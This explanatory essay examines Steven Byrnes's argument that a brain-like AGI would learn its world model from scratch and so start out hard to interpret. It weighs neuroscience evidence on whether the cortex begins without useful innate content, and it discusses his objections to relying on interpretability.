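# The learning-from-scratch argument that cortex-like world models are opaque by default

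## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

The learning-from-scratch argument holds that brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be hard to interpret by default. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical system that is as broadly capable as people and uses the same principles of learning and cognition as the human brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, argues that such a system would learn its knowledge of the world rather than have it written in by programmers, so it would contain a vast number of unlabeled concepts. A programmer who wanted the system to cure Alzheimer's disease would have no obvious way to find its concept of the disease, let alone attach a motive to it.

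The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Most of the human cortex is neocortex (or isocortex), which has six layers, and in an adult its areas handle vision, hearing, movement, language and planning. A world model is the learned store of concepts and relations between them that a person, animal or machine uses to predict what will happen and to plan. A person's world model includes knowing that a dropped glass tends to break and knowing what a mortgage is.

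Artificial neural networks are the nearest engineered comparison. A network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Engineers usually start the weights at random values, so the first outputs are noise. During training, a procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. Engineers write that procedure but not the final weights, which form a very long list of numbers that don't show why the network works. Interpreting a trained network means working out what those numbers do, such as which units or patterns over many units respond to dogs, and how the network uses that response. Researchers call this field interpretability. Here, a label is a human-readable name that reliably picks out what a concept stands for.

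### What "learning from scratch" means

The definition of learning from scratch comes from Byrnes's *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022), the second post of a fifteen-part series. A part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs start out useless to the organism, improving fitness no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within the individual's lifetime. Because the definition concerns only the usefulness of the outputs, tissue that meets it may still have structure at the start.

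Byrnes says that most deep-learning models learn from scratch, because their weights start out random and their outputs start out as garbage. By the same definition, a blank flash drive learns from scratch, since nobody can get useful information out of it until someone has written information to it. "Learning" here therefore includes ordinary storage. For neuroscientists, he offers the example of the hippocampus, a part of the cortex that deals with memory. The ability to recall is useful to an animal only once it has something to recall. He proposes that the rest of the cortex is also a form of memory, though a special one that can store webs of interconnected patterns and query itself in loops.

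He applies the idea to the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which together make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume, and calls them the Learning Subsystem. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which are active and useful from birth, form most of what he calls the Steering Subsystem. He admits in a footnote that "from birth" is a simplification, since learning could begin in the womb from sounds, movements and spontaneous waves of activity in the retina. Whether the cortex starts out useless is a contested empirical question.

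Byrnes clarifies that learning from scratch does not require a blank slate, a single learning algorithm or an absence of built-in biases. The genome can supply the learning rules, the rules for producing outputs, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as learning rates that vary by area and change as the animal grows. The cortex could run 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still qualify, though he doubts it is that varied. In an exchange with a reader under the post, he gave the example of convolutional networks, image-recognition systems whose wiring favours patterns among neighbouring pixels, wherever in the picture they fall. That wiring is a strong built-in bias, but a convolutional network with random weights recognises nothing until it is trained.

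The hypothesis also gives roles to both nature and nurture. The Steering Subsystem does not learn from scratch and can produce complete innate behaviours on its own. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run. Learning from scratch can also lead to innate behaviour. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but has no instructions for singing one. The bird would learn to sing by trial and error, and observers would rightly call the resulting song innate.

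Finally, learning from scratch can be confused with plasticity, which in neuroscience means any durable change that particular conditions trigger in the brain. For example, when a mouse wins fights, a circuit in its hypothalamus strengthens and makes it more aggressive. Byrnes treats this as a counter, a single adjustable number with a fixed function. A learning-from-scratch algorithm may have millions of adjustable numbers, and making it larger would probably help it work better after training, but it is hard to say what enlarging a fight counter would mean. Byrnes accepts that intermediate cases could exist, but reports that the examples he encounters fall clearly on one side or the other.

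One reader objected that "randomly initialised" has no clear meaning for a brain, where the first wiring and its later refinement happen together. Byrnes replied by asking whether a program that did the same useful things as the neocortex, for the same reasons, might look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm. The reader agreed that such a program was conceivable but remained sceptical about the biology. The question about programs is the one that matters for the safety argument, because engineers would be copying the algorithm and would not need to copy the brain's embryonic development.

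### The steps of the argument

Byrnes moves from neuroscience to AI safety in section 2.7 of the post. He writes the argument as continuous prose, so the numbering here is a reconstruction.

1. The human cortex learns from scratch.
2. A brain-like AGI would work on the same principles, so it would build its world model during its own lifetime, or training.
3. No human would put the content of that world model in, so the content would have no labels.
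4. People define the goals they would want to give an AGI, such as "act ethically" or "solve Alzheimer's", in terms of abstract concepts. At best those concepts lie somewhere in the unlabelled world model. Early in training they may not exist there at all.
5. Therefore programmers cannot simply write code that makes the AGI want such a goal. They would first have to find the right concept, or reach it by some indirect route.

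Only the first two premises depend on neuroscience. If engineers chose a design that learned its world model from random weights, the rest of the argument would apply to it even if the cortex turned out to contain a lot of innate knowledge.

Byrnes gives some examples of what the unlabelled store would hold. One entry is that tyres are usually black, with seventeen exceptions. Another is a hunch that a certain kind of mathematical problem, which is impossible to describe, might be solved with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The last is whatever rules of thumb Martin Luther King Jr. used to write a speech. Each entry is harder to put into words than the one before. Someone who found the entry about tyres could write it down in a sentence, but it is not clear that anyone could do the same for the rules of thumb.

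On this account, evolution faced the same difficulty. A gene that made people value having many biological descendants would spread, but the genome cannot specify which neurons will represent that concept, and some people never form it. Another researcher, writing in the magazine Asterisk, gives a more familiar example, the shame of making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. The Steering Subsystem has no concept of a scientist. That concept forms in the learned world model of someone who grew up in an industrial society, but innate circuitry has to respond to it. Byrnes's proposed solution involves predictors he calls Thought Assessors, which learn to connect patterns of thought with innate reactions.

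Byrnes holds that a learning algorithm is far simpler than the things it learns. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, his note on completing the series, he called understanding the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI dramatically easier than understanding it in full, and compared it to knowing how to train a convolutional network. The practical worry is that, if he is right, developers could have a working system well before anyone could say what was in it.

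All of this applies only if somebody builds brain-like AGI. Many researchers expect large language models (LLMs), the text-trained networks behind today's chatbots, to be enough to reach AGI, and the Asterisk essay concedes that if they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety. The essay also says that his theory has support from neuroscience but that its details are far from validated.

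### How the argument took shape

The argument began in an earlier post by Byrnes about Common Cortical Algorithm (CCA) theory and why it matters for AGI. The theory, which goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle in the 1970s, treats the neocortex as roughly 150,000 copies of one small module, all running the same algorithm. Byrnes found the theory plausible and asked how, if it were true, people could have instincts that depend on understanding. Suppose a child notices that she got one cookie and Alice got two. In the neocortex that fact might be "neural firing pattern 7482943", and no obvious mechanism connects an arbitrary learned pattern to the innate circuits behind a sense of unfairness. Byrnes observed that a programmer would have the same trouble pointing a goal system at the world through a "complicated, idiosyncratic, learned data structure". At this stage the argument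 was about attaching goals to concepts and did not address interpretability.

Byrnes published the series in 2022, with a post each Wednesday from January (*Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series halfway point*). The post on learning from scratch came out in February and the last of the fifteen in May. He has also issued the series as a preprint, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. He considers *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017) the book closest to his view of the brain. In it, Ellis and Solms divide the brain into hard-wired and soft-wired parts along a similar boundary and deny that the neocortex contains innate cognitive modules.

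Byrnes has since revised the post several times. In July 2024 he narrowed the anatomical claim, which had covered the whole telencephalon (the large upper division of the brain), and cut the learning-from-scratch share from 96% of brain volume to "more than 90%". The January 2026 revision is more relevant to opacity because it added a subsection on interpretability. He wrote in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) that he added it to answer a number of people who had told him interpretability was a silver bullet for brain-like AGI.

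### Four objections to relying on interpretability

Byrnes begins the new subsection by conceding that people might be able to understand any given entry in the world model, given enough time. He then lists four reasons not to count on this.

- Some entries may defy description. His example is the thousands of implicit rules of thumb that a charismatic salesperson has learned.
- There are too many entries. If one takes careful scrutiny, what is anyone to do about millions?
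- The entries keep changing. A brain-like AGI would go on learning as it ran, and its developers might have to keep pausing it to analyse its concepts and desires afresh.
- Pausing loses the race. A firm that keeps stopping its AGI may fall behind a more careless one that runs 100,000 AGIs at full speed.

Only the salesperson example bears on whether a concept can be read at all. The worries about number, change and competition concern labour and time, and they would keep much of their force even if every entry could be understood in an hour. At that rate, a million entries would take one person about 500 working years of 2,000 hours. That figure depends entirely on the assumed hour and a human reader, so it illustrates the kind of problem involved but is not an estimate of its size.

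"Millions" is also an illustration. Byrnes reports no count of the concepts in a human world model and no rule for where one entry stops and the next begins. But the worry about quantity holds even if the number is much too high, because a tenth as many entries would still take a person 50 working years at the same pace.

Some people argue that a brain-like AGI's world model would be easier to understand than an LLM's. Byrnes calls this a red herring, whether or not it is true, because the four problems would need an answer either way. He is right that a model can be easier to understand than an LLM and still not be easy enough. But how much easier it is still matters. If reading a cortex-like model took a thousandth of the effort that an LLM takes, the number of entries and the length of the pauses would be much less of a problem for a developer.

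He is arguing against the view that nobody needs to worry about safety because interpretability is tractable. He supports interpretability research and is willing to use it as one part of a safety plan.

### What "opaque" claims, and what reading would take

On a strong reading of the argument, people cannot interpret the content of a cortex-like world model. A weaker reading is that the content starts out uninterpreted, and that making sense of it takes work that may not succeed. One sentence in the post, "This data will not be human-interpretable", suggests the strong reading. Byrnes's reason is that humans never put the data in.

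Elsewhere he is more cautious. In the summary at the top of the same post, he calls the world model "hard-to-interpret" and says that writing code that refers to its concepts is "not straightforward". His 2026 concession about understanding any given entry is also incompatible with the strong reading as a general claim. The weak reading describes his position better, and it is what the phrase "opaque by default" means.

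Which evidence matters depends on the reading. If researchers correctly interpret even one learned concept in a system of this kind, the strong reading is false as a general claim, but that result does not count against the weak reading. The weak reading shows only that programmers must do some interpretation before they can point at a goal inside the world model. People who accept it still have to work out how much interpretation is needed.

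The work divides into three reading tasks: finding the units that carry concepts, naming them, and keeping the names correct as the model changes. For the concept of a dog, finding it means isolating the unit or recurring pattern that carries it from a great many other signals. Naming it means establishing that the pattern stands for dogs, rather than for pets or for furry things at about knee height. Keeping the name correct means noticing when it no longer fits. For example, if the system is put to work on a farm and the same pattern begins to respond to sheep, the label "dog" is now wrong.

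Byrnes's objections affect the tasks of finding patterns, naming them and keeping the names accurate in different ways. Concepts that can't be described are hard to name. The number of patterns makes finding and naming them a lot of work, and because the model never stops learning, any existing name may become wrong. Competition limits the time available for all three tasks. A technique can do well on one task and not help with another. For example, if a method isolated every pattern cleanly but named none, a programmer still wouldn't know which one meant Alzheimer's disease. A proposal for making a cortex-like model readable has to manage all three tasks, at least for the concepts on which the system's goals depend.

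## Does the cortex start from near-random connections?

Byrnes's first premise, that the human cortex learns from scratch, is a claim about how brains develop, so evidence from infants, young animals and brain tissue can count for or against it. Because he defines learning from scratch in terms of useful outputs, early order in the cortex would refute the premise only if the animal could already use it, as with circuitry that picks out faces and turns the animal's gaze towards them.

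Byrnes offers four lines of evidence and says that together they make him quite confident. The success of his wider picture of the brain and the behaviour of newborns are indirect evidence. The other two lines are how similar the cortex's areas are to each other and how some of its cells connect.

### Explanatory success and newborn behaviour

The evidence Byrnes gives the most weight is also the hardest for others to check. For years he has tried to explain facts of neuroscience and psychology on the assumption that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch. This assumption rules out a great many explanations, so he argues that if it were false, he would probably have got stuck quickly. Instead, he keeps finding explanations that strike him as elegant. He calls this evidence, not proof. It is weak evidence for other people, because he both proposes and judges the explanations,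 and nobody has counted the failures.

Newborn behaviour is a firmer test. If the cortex starts out useless, anything useful a newborn does without learning it must come from elsewhere in the brain, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus. Byrnes cites two works in support. Morton and Johnson wrote in 1991 that what newborns perceive and do is controlled mainly by structures below the cortex. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth, and gains that control slowly over the first year and beyond. According to Byrnes, they also hold that researchers on early childhood have often credited the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces.

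Byrnes warns that such evidence is hard to interpret. Newborns stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music, as well as to an adult doing the same, yet two respected books on child development state as fact that they are imitating the adult. An infant may also have learned a behaviour before anyone tests it, since a three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds. It is also hard to determine by experiment which part of a newborn's brain produces a behaviour.

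If Blumberg and Adolph are right, the premise passes an important test, but their claim is about control of movement. A newborn's visual cortex might distinguish faces from other objects before any part of the cortex could act on the result. That cortex would meet Byrnes's definition, because its outputs would not yet help the infant, even though it contained something the infant had not learned. Scans of what the young cortex responds to are therefore as relevant as studies of what infants do.

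### Cortical uniformity

Byrnes's third line of evidence is cortical uniformity, the idea behind Common Cortical Algorithm theory. In his fairly modest version, a researcher who understood in detail how one area of isocortex worked would be well on the way to understanding all the others. He accepts that areas differ in the number and thickness of their layers, in the shapes of their cells and in what they connect to, and he cites a 2016 study by Glasser and colleagues that distinguishes 180 areas. He treats these differences as different settings and wiring plans for one algorithm.

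One of his reasons is that there is a continuous gradation between the three-layered and six-layered cortex, as one would expect if they were variants of one algorithm. A programmer can gradually shrink some parts of a neural network to nothing, and each intermediate version will still be a working learning algorithm. By contrast, a sorting program can't be turned into a program for solving logic problems through small changes that each leave it useful.

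If the cortex is uniform, meaning that the algorithm is the same everywhere, something else has to explain why one adult area handles vision and another handles language, and learning can explain it. Engineers have trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to produce text, images, music and commands for robots, and the differences come largely from the training data. Byrnes says he can't see how anyone could accept uniformity and reject learning from scratch.

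The reader who had questioned the phrase "randomly initialised" replied that uniformity is a useful idea but not literally accurate, since regions differ in how they develop as well as in thickness. He doubted that anyone believed in literal uniformity except Jeff Hawkins, who has long promoted the idea of a common cortical algorithm. Byrnes responded by quoting Hawkins, who also allows for variation. Byrnes and the reader therefore agreed that cortical areas have a lot in common but are not identical.

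The inference from uniformity to learning from scratch is weaker than the case for uniformity, because the same algorithm can start from different values. Engineers can run the same transformer program from random weights or from weights produced by earlier training, and the second version works immediately. Evolution could similarly have combined one learning rule with useful starting connections that differ from area to area. People who speak of "evolutionary pretraining" hold a view like this. To rule it out, Byrnes needs a reason why evolution could not have set the starting connections, and he gives one in his fourth line of evidence.

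### Pattern separation

Pattern separation prepares signals so that a simple learner can tell similar situations apart. Byrnes explains it with the example of a restaurant chain that wants to predict sales at possible new sites from local data such as unemployment, restaurant ratings and grocery prices.

1. The data streams enter a very wide layer of units, far more numerous than the streams.
2. Each unit combines a random selection of streams. These mixing weights are fixed, so training never changes them.
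3. Each unit then applies some nonlinear rule, such as staying silent until its total input passes a threshold. Without this step the layer would only produce sums of the original streams, which a later layer could have computed for itself.
4. By luck, some of the many resulting signals are useful for predicting sales.
5. A second layer, which does learn, comes to rely on the useful signals and ignore the rest.

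The name comes from the effect on overlapping inputs. Five situations might all activate the same thirty input lines at slightly different strengths. After the random mixing, they may activate quite different sets of units.

An engineer would normally train the first layer too, but Byrnes suggests that this is harder for a brain. Training several successive layers requires a way to work out how much each early connection contributed to an error in the final output. Artificial networks use backpropagation, which neurons can't carry out in its standard form. Researchers have proposed many biologically plausible substitutes, and the reader thought Byrnes was too dismissive of them. Everyone agrees that neurons can easily train a single layer, and putting a fixed random layer in front of it gives some of the benefit of a second trainable layer.

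Neuroscientists associate pattern separation with small, numerous neurons called granule cells. An adult human has about 50 billion of them in the cerebellum, which is more than half the neurons in the brain. They are also found in the hippocampus and in layer 4, the input layer, of many areas of isocortex. Fruit flies have similar cells, called Kenyon cells, in a structure called the mushroom body.

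If the mixing is random, evolution can't usefully set the next layer's connections in advance, because a gene that fixed one of them would attach it to a different mixture of inputs in each animal. The next layer therefore has to learn what its inputs mean, however strong the evolutionary pressure for a head start. This would explain why evolution didn't give the cortex a built-in idea of an edge, even though there have been edges to see for as long as there have been eyes.

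Byrnes claims only that the mixing is random on a small scale, for example in which of a few dozen neighbouring granule cells receives which nearby input. He argues that random mixing would work well, that the genome is too small to specify billions of exact connections, and that genetically identical flies have differently connected Kenyon cells. He says he is unsure about vertebrates.

The reader accepted the argument for the cerebellum and the fly but not for the cortex. He pointed out that it fails for the motor cortex, one of the areas without the relevant granule cells. Where layer 4 does have them, neighbouring cells tend to respond to similar things because the sensory areas of the cortex form orderly maps. A random mixture of similar signals is still fairly predictable, so evolution could have prepared the next layer to receive it. He added that in the developing cortex, connections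 from layer 4 to the layers above it favour particular parts of the receiving cells, so they are not random.

After these objections, the argument is strongest for the cerebellum. But Byrnes thinks an AGI could do without a cerebellum, because people who lack one can live independently and hold a job. For the cortex, which would hold most of the world model, local randomness is a plausible conjecture, but no direct evidence supports it.

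### How much wiring fits in a genome?

Byrnes puts the size of the human genome at less than one gigabyte, which is at most eight billion bits, each storing the answer to one yes-or-no question. Divided among 50 billion granule cells, that is at most 0.16 bits per cell. Even if the genome encoded nothing else, it could store a single yes-or-no answer for fewer than one cell in six.

The shortfall is much greater for the connections of the cortex. People often estimate that the human cortex has around 100 trillion synapses (the junctions between neurons). At one bit each, a list of them would take up 12,500 gigabytes. The list would still be too long for the genome if that estimate were ten thousand times too high. One bit per synapse is also a low estimate, because it could record whether a connection is strong or weak, but picking out one partner from a thousand neighbouring cells takes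 about ten bits.

This calculation rules out a genome that lists the connections of the cortex one by one, but not one that contains compact rules for generating them. In a convolutional network, for example, nine numbers applied at a million positions in an image set nine million connection weights. Biology has such rules too. Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, describe gradients of molecules called ephrins that set the axes of the brain's visual, auditory, touch and movement maps. With a gradient, a few genes can organize a very large number of connections.

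The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls the mismatch in size the genomic bottleneck, but he draws a different conclusion from it than Byrnes does. His 2019 paper, *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, argues that animals owe much of their behaviour to innate wiring, which the genome encodes as compressed rules. Byrnes objects that the paper treats the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex might differ radically from the brainstem. The two positions are compatible if most of the innate wiring is in the brainstem.

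Capacity therefore limits the kind of knowledge that could be innate. Regular patterns take few bits to specify, and so do crude templates, such as "two dark patches above a third" for roughly detecting faces. A long list of unrelated facts can't be compressed this way, because each item needs its own bits. So the capacity argument is strong against a large store of innate facts, but has almost no force against a handful of innate categories. Evidence about those categories has to come from developing brains.

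### Order in the visual cortex before sight

Many cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, respond best to edges at a particular angle. The reader pointed out that these cells exist even in animals that have never seen anything because experimenters kept their eyelids closed. In the same animals, the inputs from the retina form an orderly map, and inputs from the left and right eyes are already separate. He added that animals can more or less find their way around as soon as their eyes open. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* (Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues, 2017) cites related evidence from monkeys. Hubel and Wiesel found orderly sequences of preferred angles in monkeys three to four weeks old, and a later report described angle preferences in monkeys aged one week.

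The order extends beyond one area. Arcaro and Livingstone (2017), in *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth*, scanned two newborn macaques, aged 10 and 18 days, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood supply that follow brain activity. Film clips produced almost no response in the visual cortex at that age, so the researchers measured which parts of the cortex became more and less active together while the monkeys were shown nothing. They mapped 16 visual areas in the same animals more than a year and a half later, then looked for those areas in the newborn data.

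All 16 areas were already distinct. Activity in each area matched its counterpart in the opposite half of the brain more closely than it matched neighbouring areas, and distant areas matched least. The correlations also showed a division into two large pathways, as in adults, and a map of visual space within areas that would later respond to faces. A simulation of the scanner's spatial blurring did not reproduce the correlations between the two halves. Two animals are a small sample, and both had been seeing for at least ten days, but ten days of vision probably would not produce an adult-like layout across the whole system. In their 2024 review, Arcaro and Livingstone also note that the maps persist in people born blind and in monkeys that grew up unable to see shapes.

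These results show that the cortex does not begin with uniformly random connections. Byrnes doesn't claim that it does, since his definition of learning from scratch allows for an innate wiring plan. A map of visual space preserves where on the retina a signal came from, but doesn't specify what the signal depicts. Angle preferences are a harder case for him, because a cell that responds to edges at a particular angle does represent some content, though this content is elementary and applies to almost every scene.

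Rewiring experiments show that the layout only loosely constrains the content. In the best-known experiment, researchers redirected signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound, and the auditory cortex processed the visual input it received. Supporters of a general-purpose cortex have long cited such results. Arcaro and Livingstone emphasise instead that the auditory cortex handled the visual input in keeping with its own inherent organisation. Both observations fit a cortex with innate maps that can be used flexibly.

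### Faces and other categories

Faces are the best candidate for an innate category. They matter to every social primate, and adult humans and macaques have patches of cortex that respond more to faces than to anything else. These patches are in much the same place in each member of the species.

Livingstone and colleagues scanned four infant macaques repeatedly from about one month of age to two years to see when the face patches appear. The animals lived with their mothers and other monkeys, so they saw plenty of faces. A pattern of face patches like the one at two years was clear at 153, 199, 207 and 277 days in the four animals. At around one month, film of other monkeys produced more activity in the same places than film of traffic or landscapes did. But film of monkeys with their faces pixelated produced about as much, so the early response was not specific to faces. The patches later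 became selective mainly because they stopped responding to other things. The researchers concluded that the region has an early and probably innate organisation, which experience then shapes.

Arcaro, Livingstone and their co-workers tested the role of experience by raising macaques without letting them see faces. For a year, the carers wore masks that hid their faces but not their hands or bodies, and dividers kept the monkeys from seeing each other. The monkeys developed patches for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places, but no face patches. They looked at hands when normal monkeys would look at faces, and later exposure to faces never produced patches as strong as normal ones. Arcaro and Livingstone conclude that face patches require experience of faces, and that innate maps determine where the patches form. For example, cells that serve the centre of the visual field tend to favour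 small, curved shapes, so the same stretch of cortex is suited to learning about faces in one animal after another.

Some evidence points the other way. Livingstone and colleagues cite other researchers' recordings of single cells that preferred faces in monkeys only 39 days old. The review *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques that were raised without seeing faces for several months and still preferred to look at faces, both human and monkey. People blind from birth also have temporal lobe regions that respond to particular categories, including faces, when the information arrives through other senses.

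Byrnes can attribute the looking preference to the brainstem, and he would expect such an innate preference to guide what the cortex learns. Livingstone and colleagues checked the amygdala and the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, because some researchers believe these structures below the cortical surface drive the development of face patches. Neither responded more to faces than to other images at any age. Scans can miss weak or immature responses, as the researchers acknowledge for the amygdala, so the source of the preference remains unknown. The results in blind people show that a face region can develop without vision, but it may still depend on experience, since blind people can learn about faces by touch.

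Selectivity for faces can also be a by-product of learning about other things. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every image containing a face from the training data of AlexNet, a standard image-recognition network. Face-selective units still appeared. They were less specific than those in a normally trained AlexNet, but the face-deprived network was not significantly worse at telling faces apart. So a response to faces in an animal that has never seen one is not enough to show that it has innate knowledge of faces. The comparison with animals is limited, though, because the masked-carer experiment found the opposite result in monkeys.

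The largest study of human infants is *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers scanned awake infants looking at pictures from twelve categories, such as animals and household objects, and deliberately left out faces. They got usable data from 101 infants aged two months, 44 aged nine months and 17 adults. For every pair of pictures, they measured how similar the resulting patterns of brain activity were, then compared the whole set of similarities across ages.

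In the ventral visual cortex, which helps recognise objects, two-month-olds already had activity patterns that grouped pictures by category. The similarities between these patterns correlated with those in adults at 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match, and at 0.65 by nine months. After allowing for simple visual properties such as colour and size, the researchers also found a distinction between animate and inanimate things. Its correlation with the brain data was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

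The early appearance of these categories gives some support to nativists, who hold that the mind starts out with a good deal of content. Nativists can also point out that a lateral region involved in recognising objects, which supposedly comes earlier in the processing sequence, lagged well behind. Its correlation with adults was only 0.12 at two months. O'Doherty and colleagues infer that categories do not simply develop from the bottom of the visual hierarchy upwards. But at the rate Byrnes uses, these two-month-olds had already been awake for more than two million seconds. The researchers also found that the infants' patterns resembled those in a deep neural network, and they conclude that infants could learn the relevant features from the statistics of what they see. The study puts the arrival of categories earlier than infants' looking behaviour had suggested, but it does not show that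 they precede experience.

### Firing sequences in brain organoids

A brain organoid is a small piece of brain tissue that researchers grow from stem cells in a dish. It has no eyes, ears or body, so researchers can use it to observe what neural tissue does without sensory input. In *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues recorded individual neurons in human organoids with forebrain-like tissue, using chips that can record from 1,024 sites at once.

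The neurons fired in bursts that lasted a few hundred milliseconds. Across eight organoids, an average of 28% of the recorded units (standard deviation 14 percentage points) fired at least twice in every burst. The researchers call these backbone units. They tended to fire in the same order from burst to burst, while the other units varied much more. Mouse organoids and slices of cortex from newborn mice also produced sequences. Flat cultures of mouse neurons did not, and the researchers had separated those neurons from each other, which removed their natural arrangement. The researchers concluded that the sequences come from an "innate preconfigured architecture" and not from experience. Another version of the abstract, in a repository record under van der Molen, omits "innate" and attributes the architecture to neurodevelopment more broadly. *Establishing mouse forebrain organoids as models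 of intrinsic cortical network assembly* adds that organoids resembling different parts of the mouse forebrain form differently organised networks without outside input.

The university's announcement, UC Santa Cruz's *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025), went much further, with a full headline that says the instructions are for understanding the world. Tal Sharf, the senior researcher, was more careful in the same announcement, saying that such systems "could serve as a basis" for representing the world. The recordings show that brain tissue organises its own timing. They do not link any sequence to an object, a place or an action, and could not have done so because the organoids received no sensory input.

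In a discussion under Byrnes's post, he and another reader considered a similar idea from the neuroscientist György Buzsáki. Buzsáki proposes that the brain begins with a dictionary of "nonsense words", patterns of activity that don't yet represent anything, and that experience matches some of them to events. Byrnes compared this to the lottery ticket hypothesis in machine learning, the idea that a large random network contains, by chance, small subnetworks well suited to a task, which training brings out. On that comparison, an innate stock of sequences is easily compatible with learning from scratch, because a nonsense word is useless until it acquires a meaning.

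Work on the hippocampus gives more reason to doubt the premise. Van der Molen and colleagues describe earlier findings that, in the third week after birth, the mouse hippocampus produces sequences like those it later produces when the mouse moves through a linear environment. Extra experience that week does not improve them. Byrnes counts the hippocampus as part of the cortex, and these sequences have an obvious future use in navigation. Still, a sequence can help a mouse find its way only after the sequence has become associated with a particular route, and mice are not born with that association.

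### Learning before birth

Byrnes's main reply to evidence of early order is that learning can begin in the womb, as he says in his footnote. He suggests that the retina's spontaneous waves might act as artificial training data for the cortex. When the reader cited angle preferences in animals with closed eyelids, Byrnes asked whether the result would hold without retinal waves.

The answer partly supported him. The reader reported that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. In one strain of mutant mice, the activity of neighbouring points is less closely coordinated during the waves. These mice fail to follow moving stripes and have disrupted responses in the visual system. So some of the order present before sight depends on activity, as we would expect if the cortex is learning. But according to Arcaro and Livingstone, genetic factors lay down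 the first maps, and the waves then refine them.

This reply makes the hypothesis harder to refute, particularly in combination with two others. If a newborn does something useful, Byrnes can credit the brainstem. If the cortex is clearly responsible, he can say that it learned before birth, and if some feature of the cortex does not depend on activity, he can count it as architecture. Each reply is reasonable and has evidence behind it, but together they leave hardly any observation of a normal newborn that could count against the hypothesis.

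The reader showed that the definition has the same problem. A learning rule's first step could be to set every connection to its adult value. A cortex with that rule would start out useless and become useful through "learning", yet all of its knowledge would come from the genome. Byrnes plainly doesn't mean to include such a case. The hypothesis is more informative if it also requires that most of what the cortex comes to contain derive from its inputs and not from the rule. Retinal waves are an intermediate case under this condition, because the genome is ultimately responsible for the inputs too. But the waves can convey very little. They can train the cortex to expect neighbouring points on the retina to be active together, which is true of nearly everything an animal will ever see.

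An experiment could still refute the hypothesis. Researchers would have to suppress spontaneous activity throughout development, let the animal use its senses for the first time, and show that its cortex immediately guided its behaviour usefully. To rule out the brainstem, they would also need to show that the behaviour disappeared when they silenced the cortex. Byrnes would find such a result very difficult to explain, but a negative result would be hard to interpret, since suppressing activity might damage the tissue in ways unrelated to learning.

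### Where researchers stand

Byrnes finds it surprisingly hard to say how many neuroscientists agree with him, because few of them ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch. A veteran of the field told him that the question sounded too much like the nature-nurture debate, which everyone had enjoyed in the 1990s and then grown tired of. The veteran recommended a 25-year-old book when Byrnes asked for an up-to-date reference.

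The positions below come from a survey by Byrnes, which he describes as a caricature, and most are his guesses about what people would say. The clearest supporter is Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist in the connectionist tradition, which explains thought through networks of simple units. O'Reilly has explicitly endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, and cites Morton and Johnson's evidence about newborns. Byrnes expects that Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George would agree with most of the hypothesis, because they contrast a "new" brain that learns with an "old" one that does not. He also thinks that many researchers who model the cortex with artificial networks assume something similar in practice.

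The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker take the opposing side, explaining the mind through specialised modules shaped by evolution. Pinker makes the case in chapter 5 of *The Blank Slate*. Byrnes also lists Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as a kind of probabilistic program. He thinks they would strongly disagree that the cortex starts without useful content. Byrnes is enthusiastic about evolutionary psychology as a subject but thinks its current framework is mistaken.

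A third group, which includes Zador and the 2019 paper *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, discusses learning and innateness for the brain as a whole. Byrnes thinks this group overlooked his hypothesis more than rejected it. Arcaro and Livingstone are not in his survey, but their position is close to his on the main point here. They extend their account of face patches to the entire cortex and argue that its specialised regions arise when experience acts on innate, general-purpose maps.

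### What the cortex starts with

The evidence shows that the cortex has an innate layout, with its areas in predictable places and its main pathways connected in a predictable way. It also has coarse maps of the senses and the body, prefers some simple features such as tilted edges, and can generate orderly activity by itself. Researchers still dispute whether it has any innate categories. A rough sensitivity to faces is possible, though the young monkeys' face patches formed only in animals that had seen faces. Human infants distinguish animate from inanimate things so early that nobody has yet ruled out an innate contribution.

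Those candidates are few, and all of them concern things that primates have been looking at for millions of years, unlike most of what an adult knows. Arcaro and Livingstone point out that people who can read have a region of visual cortex that specialises in text, in much the same place in each person, and that people who can't read lack it. Children who had played a lot of Pokémon developed regions selective for its characters. Young monkeys that learned to tell human symbols apart developed regions for those symbols, again in consistent locations. So a specialised region can appear in a predictable place even when its content is entirely learned. No one has found an innate concept of a tyre or a theorem in any cortex, and both are too recent for evolution to have supplied one.

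## Does opacity follow from learning from scratch?

Even if Byrnes is right that the cortex learns nearly everything it comes to know, the claim that a brain-like AGI's world model would start out unreadable needs a further argument. The reason he gives in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* is that humans never put the content in. But some systems are opaque without having learned from scratch, so the neuroscience matters less to the safety argument than it seems to. There are also systems that learn from scratch and are still easy to read, so something else must be responsible for the opacity.

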